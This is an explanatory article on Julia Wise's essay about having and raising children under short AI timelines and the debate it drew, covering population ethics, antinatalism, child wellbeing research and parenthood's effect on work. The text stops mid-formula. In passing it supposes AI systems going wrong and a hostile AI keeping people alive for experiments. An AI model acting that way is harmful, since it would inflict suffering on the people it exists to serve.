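# Julia Wise's essay "Raising children on the eve of AI" and the debate on having children under short AI timelines

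## What does the essay say, and how was it received?

Julia Wise, a writer in the effective altruism movement and a mother of three, published the short essay *Raising children on the eve of AI* on her blog in February 2024. She asks whether it is right to have children if artificial intelligence may soon transform or end ordinary life, and how to raise the children one already has. Other people who expect rapid progress in AI had already argued about having children, and she links to some of them. She had little to draw on about raising children beyond remarks from friends.

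Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to find out what helps others most, and then to do it. It overlaps with the rationalist community, a network of people around the forum LessWrong who study how to reason well and have long discussed the dangers of AI. Both groups use "transformative AI" to mean AI that changes work and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Their "timelines" are estimates of when such AI will arrive, and a short timeline means within about ten years.

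Wise's job gives her a good view of what people in the movement worry about. She leads the Community Health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs conferences, courses and an online forum. According to CEA's *Meet the team*, she was a social worker before she joined the staff, is one of the people members can contact about problems in the community, and has particular experience with subjects including mental health and serious interpersonal harm. From 2017 to 2020 she was also president of Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. This background doesn't include technical expertise in AI, and she doesn't claim any. She writes as a parent who knows a lot of people who think about AI for a living.

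### Publication and versions

The essay first appeared on Otherwise, Wise's blog about parenting and effective altruism. Her LessWrong post is dated 15 February 2024, and according to a note at the top, she cross-posted it "with light edits". She does not seem to have put it on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, where her consecutive posts on 12 February and 12 March were about other topics. So the public discussion of her essay took place mostly among rationalists, which probably explains why so many of the replies take the prospect of transformative AI for granted.

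The edits were indeed light, with one exception. The blog version has a section on what prompted the essay, and Wise cut it for LessWrong. She explains there that she was used to thinking about AI as "doom / not doom" and had spent less time on what kind of transformation might come. Two interviews moved her. In one, the historian Ian Morris discussed whether deep history suggests that an intelligence explosion is coming, that is, a runaway improvement in machine intelligence. In the other, Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI gave reasons to expect large changes. Wise lists four of these:

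- a shift comparable to the industrial revolution would alter people's work and personal lives a great deal;
- automation might go far enough that people no longer really have jobs;
- AI could destabilise political conflicts and make war more likely;
- very capable systems could behave unexpectedly or go wrong in many ways.

Only the last of these is about AI systems themselves misbehaving, the danger LessWrong is best known for discussing. Wise may have thought readers there needed no introduction to the subject. But the cut removed her clearest statement that she was writing about more than extinction, so LessWrong readers have to infer that from the list of futures that follows.

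The remaining differences are small. The blog has a line about getting kittens that the LessWrong text lacks. It also calls spending a lot on childcare "one option" for parents with important work, while the LessWrong text calls it "one compromise".

### The essay in outline

Wise begins by describing a feeling of living in "some kind of twilight world" that is about to get much darker or much brighter, though she can't tell which. Most of the time, she pictures her children going to college and having jobs, "but with better phones". She then lists four futures that she finds harder to imagine. AI might kill or incapacitate a lot of people. There might be more war, pandemics and general chaos. There might be a utopia without scarcity, in which people perhaps live as "uploads", minds that run on computers. Or something might happen that she hasn't thought of. These futures overlap, since a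 chaotic decade could come before the utopia, and she doesn't estimate how likely any of them is.

In Wise's view, even slow change would upset the plan she sees other families following, from good marks to a good college to a career and a nice life. She compares today's parents to people in 1750 who trained their children as blacksmiths or shoemakers when factories were coming. But she adds that in 1750 it would have been too early to give up teaching a trade, because the factory and the steam engine took a while to replace older kinds of work. She also notes that many groups in history have wrongly believed the world was about to end, and she does not want to be "a crackpot" who leaves her children unready for a fairly normal life.

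The comparison is more reassuring than it first appears, because a child who learned smithing in 1750 could expect to spend a working life at the forge. It counts against ordinary schooling only if AI spreads much faster than steam did, and Wise does not say how fast she expects it to spread. She does remark that her children might get only "another 5 or 10 or 20 years", but there she is asking how long a life has to be to be worth having, not making a forecast.

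Some readers doubted the premise. A commenter on LessWrong argued that an invasion of Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips, would set AI back by at least five years and possibly two decades. An early reader of the blog thought that the AI of the 2020s was closer to data mining than to intelligence, and that the main danger was people trusting it too much. Neither objection weakens the essay much, because Wise had already acknowledged that she might be wrong about the timing or "entirely wrong".

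She next asks whether it is all right to have children at all, and considers fairness to the child separately from the effect on the parents' work. She thinks a reasonably happy life cut short is better than no life, though she says she has not properly thought through the population ethics (how to value bringing people into existence) of futures worse than death. She accepts both parents who put personal life first and people who put their work first.

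The rest of the essay is about daily life. Wise's children go to school and do other normal things, a choice she discussed again in a later post, *Why we're still doing normal school*. She also tries to be "more grasshopper, less ant", after the fable, with more travel and more hugs. She thinks that in many futures no preparation will matter, and that in others the useful preparation is too strange to predict, so when she discusses skills she considers only the futures in which some skills matter and a parent can guess which. She would rather not rush to introduce her children to chatbots.

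Wise writes that she and her husband tell their children "not a lot" about all this. One child became interested in human extinction after learning about the dinosaurs, and used to check the window for asteroids. The family has occasionally talked about AI, and somewhat more about biological risks, but the children do not really grasp anything worse than the pandemic they have lived through. Wise thinks they worry more about climate change and the loss of panda habitats because they have heard more about those from people outside the family.

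In all this Wise is thinking aloud as a parent, and she signals it with phrases like "my guess" and "I haven't really looked into". Her evidence is a friend's story about a priest, some quotations from other parents and a general claim about happiness at different ages. She gives no probabilities. A LessWrong commenter who expected human-level AI within two decades put the chance of massive job losses at 30 to 50 per cent, of a catastrophe that kills millions at 3 to 6 per cent, and of one that kills billions at 0.2 to 0.5 per cent. The commenter didn't explain how they reached these figures, so it is not obvious that Wise would have gained much by offering her own. But without her estimates, readers can't tell how much more likely disaster would have to become before she changed her mind about anything.

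### The passage from C. S. Lewis

Wise closes with a passage that the novelist and Christian writer C. S. Lewis wrote in 1948, three years after Hiroshima. If an atomic bomb is going to destroy us all, Lewis wrote, "let that bomb when it comes find us doing sensible and human things". His examples include praying, teaching, bathing the children and talking to friends over a pint and a game of darts. He thought that bombs may break our bodies but need not dominate our minds. Wise finds the passage useful but thinks it does not do justice to the aim of trying hard to prevent futures in which everyone is destroyed.

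Wise's reservation matters more for her readers than it did for most of Lewis's, because some of hers work on making AI safe, while hardly anyone who read Lewis in 1948 could do much about nuclear weapons. One commenter, who wanted children and did not expect to have any influence on AI, accepted Lewis's advice as written, reasoning that a player with no valid moves may as well go on with the present game. Another was sure that Lewis would have supported preventing a nuclear calamity, and saw no conflict between that and his advice. Lewis's passage partly supports this view, since his list of sensible things to do includes "working", which for a safety researcher would include trying to avert the disaster.

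A less friendly commenter on the LessWrong version of *Raising children on the eve of AI* suggested that many hibakusha, the survivors of the atomic bombings of Japan, and their children might call the Lewis passage badly oversimplified or outright wrong. This is a good objection, because Lewis's picture depends on a bomb that interrupts a game of darts and ends everything, and the hibakusha had to live on afterwards. But the commenter was guessing at their views and cited no testimony. The objection also applies more to Lewis than to Wise, who had said she was assuming a worst case of death and no "dystopia or torture scenario".

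One commenter went further than Lewis and proposed behaving, as far as is realistic, as though utopia had already arrived, especially with one's own children. Under that rule, people would have children, teach them to be happy and not bored, and also tell them about the dangers, since children love scary stories. This answers most of Wise's questions, but it ignores the bad futures that made her ask them.

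### Reception

The essay drew 48 comments on LessWrong, many from parents describing what they did at home. With 288 points, it stands 40th in the site's ranking of posts from 2024. There were 4,826 posts that year, according to *Voting Results for the 2024 Review*, so the essay is in the top one per cent. Points measure how much readers liked a post when they came across it, which gives a short, warm piece on a personal subject an advantage over a technical one.

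The site's moderators also "curated" the essay, which they do for a small number of posts they want more people to read. The moderator who wrote the notice had become a parent three months earlier and planned to have only one child, so the decision to have a child was settled, but how to raise one "in the current world" remained rather open. The moderator wanted to see more work on how to protect a child's psychological wellbeing while being honest that you think extinction is likely and near, and on how parents can stay productive and keep ambitious goals. The moderator also described the unexpected weight of wanting very much to give the child a good world and feeling unable to ensure it.

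Wise's essay gives parents little help with being honest with their children about AI. She never says she thinks extinction is likely, and her children had not understood enough to be frightened. The conversation will be harder for a parent with a gloomier forecast or an older child.

Each year LessWrong's users go back to older posts and judge which have lasted. A post needs at least one written review to reach the final vote, and Wise's essay received one. The reviewer called it "an insightful attempt to explore a novel issue" and, having given the matter little thought before, tried to reach her conclusions independently. The reviewer reasoned that parents have always tried to pass on their values and equip children for a decent life, and that if AI abolishes the competition for good positions, or changes what it rewards, parents can give more of their attention to the child's welfare.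 This agrees with Wise, but it is the view of one reader who had just read her essay. The essay was new mainly in discussing how to bring children up. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had already written on whether it still makes sense to have children, and Anna Salamon and Oliver Habryka had discussed the same question for people concerned with existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects). Wise links to these discussions at the end of her essay.

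General readers heard of the essay a year and a half after it came out, when *New York* magazine's issue of 6–19 October 2025 carried Benjamin Wallace's *The Techno Optimist's Guide to Future-Proofing Your Child* (2025). Wallace opened the article with Wise and interviewed her about the futures her children might face. He credited her with articulating "a new kind of parenting anxiety" and taking on a question that no bestselling author on child-rearing had asked. His summary is firmer than her text, since he wrote that Wise suggested the familiar path from school to college to career would "expire" within her children's lifetimes. She had written that it seemed "really likely" to "change a lot" at some point in those lifetimes, and conceded a few lines later that she might have the whole thing wrong.

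## Is it fair to a child to be born into a world that may soon end?

Wise takes the worry to be that it is unfair to create lives that will end before they reach their potential. She finds this "very unintuitive", and her answer amounts to a short argument:

1. If someone will have a reasonably happy life, it is better for that person to live and die early than never to be born.
2. Most children, from the age of about one, are having a pretty good time overall.
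3. So even if her own children get only another 5, 10 or 20 years, those years are well worth having for them.

The conclusion depends on her assumption that the worst case is death, because the first step covers only lives that are reasonably happy.

Wise also writes that in the 1980s a friend's parents asked their priest whether it was all right to have a child, given the risk of nuclear war, and "fortunately for my friend, the priest said yes". Wise and her husband asked their own older children, who said they were glad to be alive even if humans don't last much longer.

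It would be hard to find a parent whom that answer didn't please, but it is weak evidence.

A LessWrong commenter called the priest story "indexical sleight of hand" and asked whether there wouldn't have been a baby boom in the 1990s if priests in the 1980s had said no. In other words, if the priest had said no, the couple might have waited and had a different child, who would now be just as glad about that answer. Only people who were born can comment on such decisions. That includes Wise's children, who are also happy, talking to their parents, and too young to grasp anything much worse than a pandemic.

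### How happy children are

Wise says there is no good data on children's happiness, perhaps because it is hard to know how meaningful their answers are. She relies instead on the finding that happiness follows a U-shaped curve over a lifetime, with people happiest when young and when old and least happy in middle age, and she places children at the young end.

Commenters questioned the curve of happiness by age, but mostly the part covering later life. One thought that happiness simply falls with age. Another wondered whether it appears to rise in later life only because unhappy people die before 50, then noticed that too few people die by that age to explain much of the rise. Neither objection weakens Wise's argument, which requires only that happiness be high in youth.

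The curve has changed at its young end. Wise was relying on a well-supported finding, since the economists Blanchflower, Bryson and Xu (2025) note in *The declining mental health of the young* that researchers have replicated the U-shape more than 600 times. But they found that in the United States and the United Kingdom the corresponding midlife hump in unhappiness has disappeared, and ill-being now falls steadily with age. In the American data, they counted people as in despair if they reported bad mental health on all of the past 30 days. Between 2009 and 2023/24, the share in despair rose from 5.6 to 9.3 per cent among women under 25 and from 3.0 to 6.6 per cent among men under 25, while it stayed roughly constant in the oldest group. In online surveys from 44 countries, 13.7 per cent of people aged 18 to 24 counted as distressed, compared with 0.9 per cent of those aged 65 to 74.

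Other recent work supports this. *The Global Flourishing Study*, which covers 22 countries, reports that a broad index of wellbeing is flat from ages 18 to 49 and rises afterwards. *The generational happiness switch in Norway* reports that people aged 18 to 24 there have given the lowest scores every year since 2020. *Subjective well-being across the life course among non-industrialized populations* found varied patterns in rural subsistence communities, where wellbeing was more likely to be lower after midlife than higher, so the curve may never have been part of human nature.

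All this undermines Wise's use of the curve, but it doesn't show that her children are unhappy, because the studies are mainly of adults. There is more direct evidence about children aged eight and over than Wise suggests. Children's Worlds (2020) surveyed over 128,000 children aged about 8, 10 and 12 in 35 countries and regions about how satisfied they were with life and how often they felt happy or sad. The average score for ten-year-olds ranged from 7.6 out of 10 in Vietnam to 9.4 in Albania, and did not seem to follow national wealth. In most countries, scores tended to fall as children got older.

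Life satisfaction continues to fall in adolescence. Orben, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectories of adolescent life satisfaction*, followed 37,076 people aged 10 to 24 in Britain and Germany and found that this drop is almost universal and steeper than at any point in adulthood. In The Children's Society's *How Has Children's Wellbeing Changed?* (2026), British 10- to 15-year-olds' average happiness with their lives was 7.43 out of 10 in 2022/23, the lowest since the survey began in 2009/10. About 9 per cent scored below the midpoint. In a separate international survey in 2022, a quarter of British 15-year-olds did, though the British sample did not meet all the survey's requirements. The charity's newer *The Good Childhood Report* (2026) puts low wellbeing at 10 per cent in its own household survey.

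So most children who can answer a questionnaire say that their life is going well, as the second step of Wise's argument requires. But her 5, 10 and 20 years differ in quality, because a child who lives to twenty goes through the adolescent decline in wellbeing, while one who lives to ten gets mostly the better years before it. The risk of unhappiness also varies between children. The Children's Society links low wellbeing to money troubles, bullying, having no friends and feeling unsupported by family, and prospective parents can judge some of these for themselves.

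Wise begins with very young children, for whom the evidence is thinnest. Lam and Gatt (2025), in *Measuring mental wellbeing in children aged 5 to 12 years*, describe a shortage of thorough, well-tested wellbeing questionnaires for younger children. They tested their own questionnaire on 99 children and their parents, and the two sets of scores differed enough that they warn against relying on parents alone. Wise's impression that toddlers are having a good time is probably right, but it is a parent's impression, and a one-year-old can't answer questions to confirm it.

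The argument also needs a comparison with not existing, which no survey can supply. A score of 7 out of 10 does not mean that a life is seven points better than not existing, since the scale has no mark for nonexistence. Nor can a survey show how children would feel in the future wars and pandemics that Wise also lists as possibilities. These children answered in fairly ordinary times, so their answers are a much better guide to a childhood that ends suddenly than to one spent in those conditions.

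### Whether existence can be better for someone

One commenter on the essay objected to the words "better for them", even for a child who will be happy. The commenter argued that someone who never exists has no point of view and no fortunes, so there is nothing to compare the child's life with. The commenter suggested that Wise should have written "fortunately for me, the priest said yes", since she is the one who gained a friend.

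Another commenter replied that this is a classic question in population ethics, and that Wise was writing from the total view, which holds that an outcome is better the more total wellbeing it contains. That view supports her conclusion, because ten happy years add to the total. A world with the child is therefore better than one without, provided that other people don't lose more than the child gains. This argument doesn't require imagining the perspective of a child who was never conceived.

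On the total view, adding a happy child makes the world better, but Wise wrote that life was better for the child. The total view also commits her to more than she wants. It counts every happy child that people decide not to have as a loss, so parents who accept it would need a reason to stop at three children.

The objector seems to hold a person-affecting view, on which an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. A child whose existence depends on the parents' decision is not such a person, so the child's happiness gives them no reason to have the child, and the shortness of the life gives them no reason not to. Wise can accept this because she is answering a charge of unfairness. She only has to show that the child would have no complaint, not that being born would benefit the child.

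Wise could avoid the objection and keep most of her wording by using a distinction from the British philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he suggested that causing someone to exist can be good for that person even if it is not better for them than the alternative. "Better" compares how a person fares in two situations, and in one of these the person doesn't exist. Whether a life is good for someone depends only on whether it contains enough worth having. Wise's first step then becomes the claim that a short, reasonably happy life is good for the child who lives it, which is enough for her argument.

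Parfit's work also helps with the complaint that a child born now will be deprived of a full life. Dying at ten is bad for a child who could otherwise have lived to eighty. But the parents could not have given that child a safer start by waiting, because a child conceived years later would be a different person. Their choice is between having this child, with an uncertain future, and never having this child. Anyone who thinks they should still wait needs a reason other than the interests of the child they would have had.

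On the strict person-affecting view, however, a child's happiness can't count in favour of creating it, so its misery apparently can't count against creating it either. Hardly anyone accepts this. Many people instead hold what the philosopher Jeff McMahan named "the Asymmetry", the view that the prospect of a life worse than none is a strong reason not to create it, while the prospect of a good life is little or no reason to create one. On that view, happy years do not simply cancel the risk of terrible ones, so the condition Wise set aside matters much more.

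### The antinatalist objection

One commenter told Wise that "it's not fair to the kids to give birth to them", whether the world ends in a year, in ten years or never, because every child will die. The commenter wished never to have been born and said that millions of others felt the same. Somebody replied that the millions were out of billions, "and the billions have it". That reasonably answers a claim about how most lives turn out, but it won't satisfy someone who thinks that parents may not gamble with another person's life even at good odds. A third commenter agreed that birth can't be consensual, but said that much of parenting isn't either and that all a parent can do is apologise.

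The South African philosopher David Benatar gave antinatalism its best-known defence in a book of 2006. He starts from four claims about pleasure and pain:

| | If the person exists | If the person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Its presence is bad | Its absence is good, even though nobody enjoys it |
| Pleasure | Its presence is good | Its absence is not bad, because nobody misses it |

Benatar argues that never existing is better than existing when it comes to pain. When it comes to pleasure, he holds that existing has no real advantage, since a person who never exists is not deprived of anything. He concludes that any life containing some pain is a harm to the person who has it, however much pleasure comes with it and whether it lasts ten years or eighty.

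Benatar's main argument for the table is that its four claims explain the Asymmetry, which is that we seem to have a duty not to create miserable people but no duty to create happy ones. A simpler explanation is that creating a miserable child leaves somebody with a grievance, while failing to create a happy one does not. This explains both judgements without implying that every birth is a harm.

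The objection that Wise faced is also a problem for Benatar's table. If a person who never exists has no point of view, it is hard to see how the absence of pain can be good for that person. Benatar could say that it is impersonally good, but then it seems arbitrary to deny that the absence of pleasure is impersonally bad. A critic who uses the missing point of view against Wise therefore can't easily rely on Benatar's argument as well.

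His second argument is that people's biases lead them to underestimate how bad their lives are. If so, neither the surveys nor the gladness of Wise's children is strong evidence against his view. This argument is harder to refute because it discounts the testimony that might refute it. But some bias towards cheerfulness would show only that lives are less good than people report, not that most lives are bad.

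Most antinatalists would advise against having children even without AI, but one LessWrong commenter connected that advice to AI. In 2012 the commenter had urged people to delay having children until humanity better understood its situation and what it could hope for. The commenter now expected superintelligence within five years, and so thought people would not have to wait much longer.

### Whether a happy childhood needs a future

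A LessWrong user who had always wanted children asked whether AI timelines had become too short to have them. Besides an early death, the user feared that a doomed child's happiness might be "fundamentally false and devoid of meaning", because childhood joy seemed "inextricable from a sense of hope for the future". The user also asked how a parent could look at such a child and not already be in mourning.

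Nearly everyone who took up this point disagreed. The parent of a toddler remembered being happy as a child while reading books and playing games, with no thought of the future. Another commenter wrote that if a happy child is certain to be dead in five years, that is sad but doesn't nullify the happiness now. The strongest reaction came from someone who was having a child that year and had worked for about four years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose staff are among the most pessimistic forecasters of AI. This commenter was almost offended on behalf of young children, and thought the idea treated their everyday experience as worth less than an adult's.

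They seem to be right about small children. The idea is more plausible for older ones, who think about what is coming. In the Norwegian research, young people often said they feared how the future would affect them. Worry about climate change did not seem to reduce their quality of life much, but a sense that Norway was becoming a worse society to live in did. Expecting an AI catastrophe might harm a teenager in a way it would not harm a four-year-old. In a separate discussion of whether to have a baby, one commenter said that it might matter to the child that it is going to die.

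One commenter in the original thread rejected Wise's first step. The commenter had never understood how anyone could be content with less than a hundred years of life, and thought that until everybody can have a "billion-year adventure" it is better to have fewer people who die. This view is consistent, but it counts against nearly every birth so far, and short timelines add little to it.

Others appealed to history. One asked whether you wouldn't still have children if you lived at a time when they would probably die of smallpox before adulthood. Someone objected that smallpox kills children more or less separately, while AI would kill them all together, and that people might reasonably decide differently in the two cases. The difference matters a great deal to parents, who could hope that some of their children would survive smallpox, and even more to humanity. It matters less to the question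 of fairness, because a child with an even chance of growing up has that same chance whether or not its siblings share its fate.

The blogger Scott Alexander had made similar comparisons in *Please Don't Give Up On Having Kids Because Of Climate Change* (2021). Five hundred years ago, he wrote, an average child had about a 40 per cent chance of dying of disease before five, and most survivors faced a life of hard labour. He argued that anyone who thinks quality of life is a reason for well-off Americans not to have children now is implicitly saying that nobody before 1900 should have had any. Antinatalists, he added, at least accept that implication. He also pointed out that parents since the Second World War have had children despite a nuclear risk that was probably well above 1 per cent at times, and said he is grateful that his did.

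His gratitude has the same weakness as the story of the priest. His case is also easier than Wise's, because he could cite a scientific consensus that climate change will be very bad without ending civilisation, and he considered a 1 per cent chance of apocalypse only as a precaution. Many people who worry about AI put the danger far higher. The comparison with child mortality still applies to them, since 40 per cent is a large risk too. But it shows only that people had children despite the risk, often without reliable contraception, and it will persuade only readers who already think those parents did nothing wrong.

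### Futures worse than death

In the discussion about having a baby, one commenter called the decision "basically a freeroll", a bet that can't lose. The commenter reasoned that if AI goes well, the child lives in a utopia, and if it goes as badly as the pessimists expect, everyone dies quickly and the decision hardly matters. The commenter acknowledged that intermediate outcomes were possible. The argument leaves these out, along with futures in which the child survives but would rather not have.

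Zvi Mowshowitz's 2023 post of practical advice for people worried about AI encourages them to have children. One reader felt "very averse" to doing so because of s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a vast scale. The reader conceded that a child might live for billions of years in utopia, but said the child might also "suffer unimaginably", and that imposing this risk on somebody new is different from accepting it for oneself.

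Another commenter was puzzled that this got agreement votes, since most people on the site seemed to think it very unlikely that people alive today would suffer in that way. Someone else replied that a hostile AI might not kill us, because keeping people or copies of them alive would take few resources and it might use them in experiments. The first commenter cited a 2017 talk in which the researcher Max Daniel argued that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction from AI.

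Daniel's claim is about something broader than a child's prospects, as the reader's own explanation makes clear. On common definitions, a thousand copies of the present Earth would count as an s-risk because they would contain a thousand times as much suffering. So would spreading the suffering of wild animals to other planets, or running computer programs that can feel pain. A person could think all of these quite likely and still think a child born today has almost no chance of being tortured by a machine.

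Suppose a good life is worth G to the child, a terrible one is worth −B, and never existing is worth zero. If p is the chance of a terrible life, the gamble favours the child when (1 − p) × G is greater than p × B, or when p is below G/(G + B). If a terrible life is 50 times as bad as a good life is good, a ratio invented for illustration, p would have to be below 1/51, or about 2 per cent.

The limit depends heavily on the assumptions. If the good life lasts only ten years instead of eighty and is worth an eighth as much, while the terrible one is as bad as before, the limit falls to about a quarter of 1 per cent. Wise's two worries therefore make each other worse, because the shorter the happy life a parent expects, the less risk of a terrible one it can outweigh. If the good life again lasts eighty years, but there is also a 10 per cent chance of a utopia worth 100 ordinary good lives,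 the limit rises to about 21 per cent.

The sum also works only if good lives can make up for bad ones, which believers in the Asymmetry deny. If G counts for nothing, the limit is zero, and no parent in history has met it, because every child has had some chance of a terrible life. People who give happiness a little weight get a low limit that can be met. For them, as for Wise, the answer depends on how likely the child in particular is to suffer terribly, and nobody in the exchange under Mowshowitz's post gave a figure for that.

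## What do short timelines change for would-be parents and their work?

Even if a short life would be good for a child, a couple may still wonder whether to spend their time and money raising one. Effective altruists were arguing about this before short AI timelines became part of the debate.

### The argument from money

In October 2013 Jeff Kaufman, Wise's husband, discussed on LessWrong an argument by the philosopher Stuart Rachels. Raising a child costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, that money would do far more good as famine relief, and so having children is immoral. Kaufman's post is one of 26 on family planning that a LessWrong user summarises in *Should you have children?*

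By Rachels's argument, buying a large house or taking up an expensive hobby would also be wrong. A parent in the EA Forum discussion *Why do EAs have children?* gives the usual reply, that effective altruism is about using well the resources a person has decided to give, and that most people draw a line between those and what they keep for their own lives. This won't persuade Rachels, who thinks the line is in the wrong place. But nearly everyone who gives to charity keeps something back, so it is odd to single out children.

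A 2016 LessWrong post instead estimated the cost of a year of healthy life for one's own child. This makes sense on the total view, which counts the child's happiness as a benefit. Short timelines affect the calculation in a way I would not have guessed, so I work through it below with invented numbers.

Suppose a child costs $20,000 a year until 18. If the child lives to 80, each year of life costs $4,500. If the world ends when the child is ten, each year costs $20,000, over four times as much. But a famine relief charity that saves a newborn's life for a fixed sum would also provide ten years of life instead of eighty, so its cost per year rises eightfold. Short timelines therefore make having a child more cost-effective relative to famine relief. This doesn't rebut the case for putting the same money or working hours into preventing the catastrophe.

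### Wise on parenthood and work

In *Raising children on the eve of AI*, Wise treats whether to have children as "a different question" for people who think their work could affect how AI turns out. She finds it valid for them to feel entitled to make major personal decisions freely, even if their work suffers somewhat, and also valid to care more about the work going as well as it can than about personal fulfilment.

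Both attitudes assume that children take something away from work, and Wise thinks they do. She has heard theories that parenthood makes people more productive or motivated, but doesn't "really buy" them, "especially for mothers". Parents disagree about whether having children motivates them. One commenter on LessWrong felt more driven to work on existential risk because a catastrophe too late to affect the commenter could still hit their children. But a parent commenting on *Tentative reasons you might be underrating having kids*, an EA Forum post, had not started to think further ahead after having a child, and had become more open to altruism with very quick results. The parent offered to reconsider if anyone had studied people's altruism before and after they had children.

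Wise does think it would be "corrosive" for a field to treat not having children as a sign of dedication. People might then forgo children to impress colleagues, even if their work didn't require it. The same EA Forum commenter thought movements that frown on children will drive away talented people, in which case a field with this norm could lose more work than it gains.

People who dislike this norm can easily end up denying that children detract from their parents' other work. A LessWrong commenter described this mistake in 2021, guessing that children usually do detract from other major projects, that pressure against having them is still harmful, and that people reject the first claim because they feel the second so strongly. Wise avoids the mistake. In suggesting that parents spend a lot on childcare, she also acknowledges that children take time from work, some of which parents who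 have the money can buy back.

### Habryka and Salamon

The debate Wise links to took place over Zoom in February 2021. The speakers were Oliver Habryka, who leads the team that runs LessWrong, and Anna Salamon, who co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches workshops on reasoning. The organisers didn't record it because they wanted people to speak freely, but both speakers had summarised their positions in the announcement, *Anna and Oliver discuss Children and X-Risk*.

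Habryka thinks reducing existential risk will require ambitious plans on a world scale. His sense is that people tend to stop trying to do ambitious things once they have children, and that they have much less freedom to change plans or try experiments.

Salamon claims that most human activity is "fake", meaning that its real motives differ from its stated purpose. For example, someone may work on AI risk mainly to avoid feeling afraid, or to feel busy and important. She thinks work that is less fake gets much better results, particularly on subjects as confusing as AI risk. She also suspects that almost everyone has a basic desire for children, often a barely conscious one that becomes clearer between the ages of 20 and 40. She thinks people who act in line with this desire are more likely to do something real.

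These positions are compatible, since a parent could work fewer hours and choose better projects. They disagree about which matters more, and a short horizon makes the lost hours matter more. A researcher who works at half capacity for two years after a birth loses a year's work, which is about 3 per cent of what they could do in thirty years but 20 per cent of what they could do in five. But if Habryka is right that the loss of ambition lasts, the horizon makes less difference, because parents lose a similar share of their work either way.

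Short timelines weaken another argument from the same discussion more, that children are a long-term investment in AI research because they may take up their parents' concerns. One commenter hoped for a new generation of researchers in the 2040s. In December 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked on Twitter whether the last person who would ever be employable in intellectual work had already been born. Anyone who takes that possibility seriously can't expect a baby to grow up in time to help.

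### What the figures show

When a commenter asked for data, one of those who supplied some had looked through a collection of scientists' biographies, using marriage as a stand-in for having children. About 27 per cent of the scientists were unmarried, compared with about 15 per cent of the population. Another commenter, responding to a similar comparison of 26 with 15 per cent, found it "rather encouraging" because the numbers were not that different.

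Taken at face value, the figures of 27 and 15 per cent mean that a married person was about half as likely as an unmarried one to become a famous scientist.

Commenters on the other side named successful people with children, including Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Judea Pearl. One who had read many biographies said that important politicians and entrepreneurs nearly always had children, and most scientists did too. But about 85 per cent of people have children, and one commenter estimated that only about 7 per cent are childless by choice. Even if parenthood halved a person's chance of success, about 74 per cent of successful people would still be parents.

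None of this separates the effects of having children from differences between the people who have them. Someone obsessed with physics may never look for a spouse, and marrying wouldn't have made them less obsessed. Someone who can build a company can probably organise childcare. One commenter mentioned a paper arguing that great scientists stop producing great work soon after they marry, but didn't trust it much. Another pointed out that marriage rates vary by country and period, as do the fields in which people make discoveries and the ages at which they make them.

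A better test would compare people who wanted children and had them with people who wanted them but were infertile, since the second group did not choose work over family. Two commenters suggested something like this, but nobody produced results.

Differences between men and women are a further difficulty. Famous men of earlier centuries often had wives who took care of everything besides their husbands' work. A commenter gave the example of the agronomist Norman Borlaug, who travelled the world while his wife raised the children. His career is weak evidence of what happens to a father who does half the childcare, and weaker evidence for a mother. One commenter's impression, which was not based on a calculation, was that having children cuts a woman's chance of a major achievement by at least 40 per cent, with a weaker and less certain effect for men.

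The best support for Wise's remark about mothers is an analysis of older people's finances that a commenter quoted. In that analysis, unmarried women without children had 12 to 31 per cent more income than unmarried mothers, while unmarried childless men had no income advantage over unmarried fathers. But income late in life is a poor measure of useful work, and the two groups of women may already have differed before any of them had children.

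One participant also doubted that famous people were the right ones to study, because Musk was going to be ambitious anyway. The participant worried more about people on the cusp of attempting something difficult, who might manage it with an ambitious community around them but might otherwise "slide into mediocrity". Biographies provide little evidence about this group, because few are written about people who nearly achieved something.

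### Putting children off

Salamon (2022) returned to the subject in *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?* to ask which parts of ordinary life people should suspend because of AI. Her answer depends on how long the emergency will last and how well people know what to do about it. Skipping sleep may help with a task due in five hours but is a bad way to get more done in a year. If nobody knows which actions will help, it is also unwise to give up general abilities, health and friendships for more hours on one plan.

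In *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?*, Salamon writes that she would not be surprised if the most dangerous period came within a couple of years or after more than thirty. She is more confident that people lack good plans for making AI safe, and she bases her advice mainly on that. She therefore wants people to keep pursuing their long-term goals, and is "actively not excited" about anyone shelving plans for romance or children because AI risk seems to demand it. She admits that this is probably the hardest of her opinions to justify.

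Part of her reason was personal, as she explained in a comment. Around 2016 she really wanted to try for a child, but thought that short timelines and her ability to contribute to AI safety meant she probably shouldn't. She examined her feelings carefully and consulted people she trusted, most of whom saw no problem then or a few years later. She still ended up in "a sort of bleached out depression" and found it hard to care about anything. She believes the decision was partly responsible.

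This is one person's explanation of her own state of mind, and she says the connection was very hard to perceive. Her account is better evidence about forecasts, because a child born in 2017 would be nine now, so the years that short timelines seemed to rule out did arrive.

Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had objected to treating AI and daily life as separate. He wrote that a parent who saves for a child's college fees should also look for ways to reduce the risk that AI kills the child first. Salamon's story moved him towards her view on having children. He suggested that having them for the sake of inner harmony could be wise, even for someone who thinks it won't directly help with existential risk.

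In a later discussion, someone proposed that people with short timelines could wait to have children, since a superintelligence would presumably find ways to extend fertility. Salamon is wary of such plans, especially for people near the end of their fertile years. Waiting works only if superintelligence arrives soon, goes well and solves this problem. If it arrives late, people who waited may have missed their chance to have children.

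### When the hard years come first

A short horizon can also change what parents get out of having a child. Several people on LessWrong argued that parenting is hardest early on and becomes more rewarding later. One compared the first years to a dip that parents can sustain for "a year or three" but not permanently. This person concluded that someone who assigns a substantial probability to disaster within two years has a solid reason not to spend those years pregnant or with an infant.

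An invented example shows how short the horizon has to be. Suppose a baby costs a parent 2 points of happiness a year for two years, then adds 1 point a year for as long as the world lasts. Each year counts only if the world survives it, and the chance of that is q every year. The expected total is:

−2(q + q²) + q³ + q⁴ + q⁵ + …

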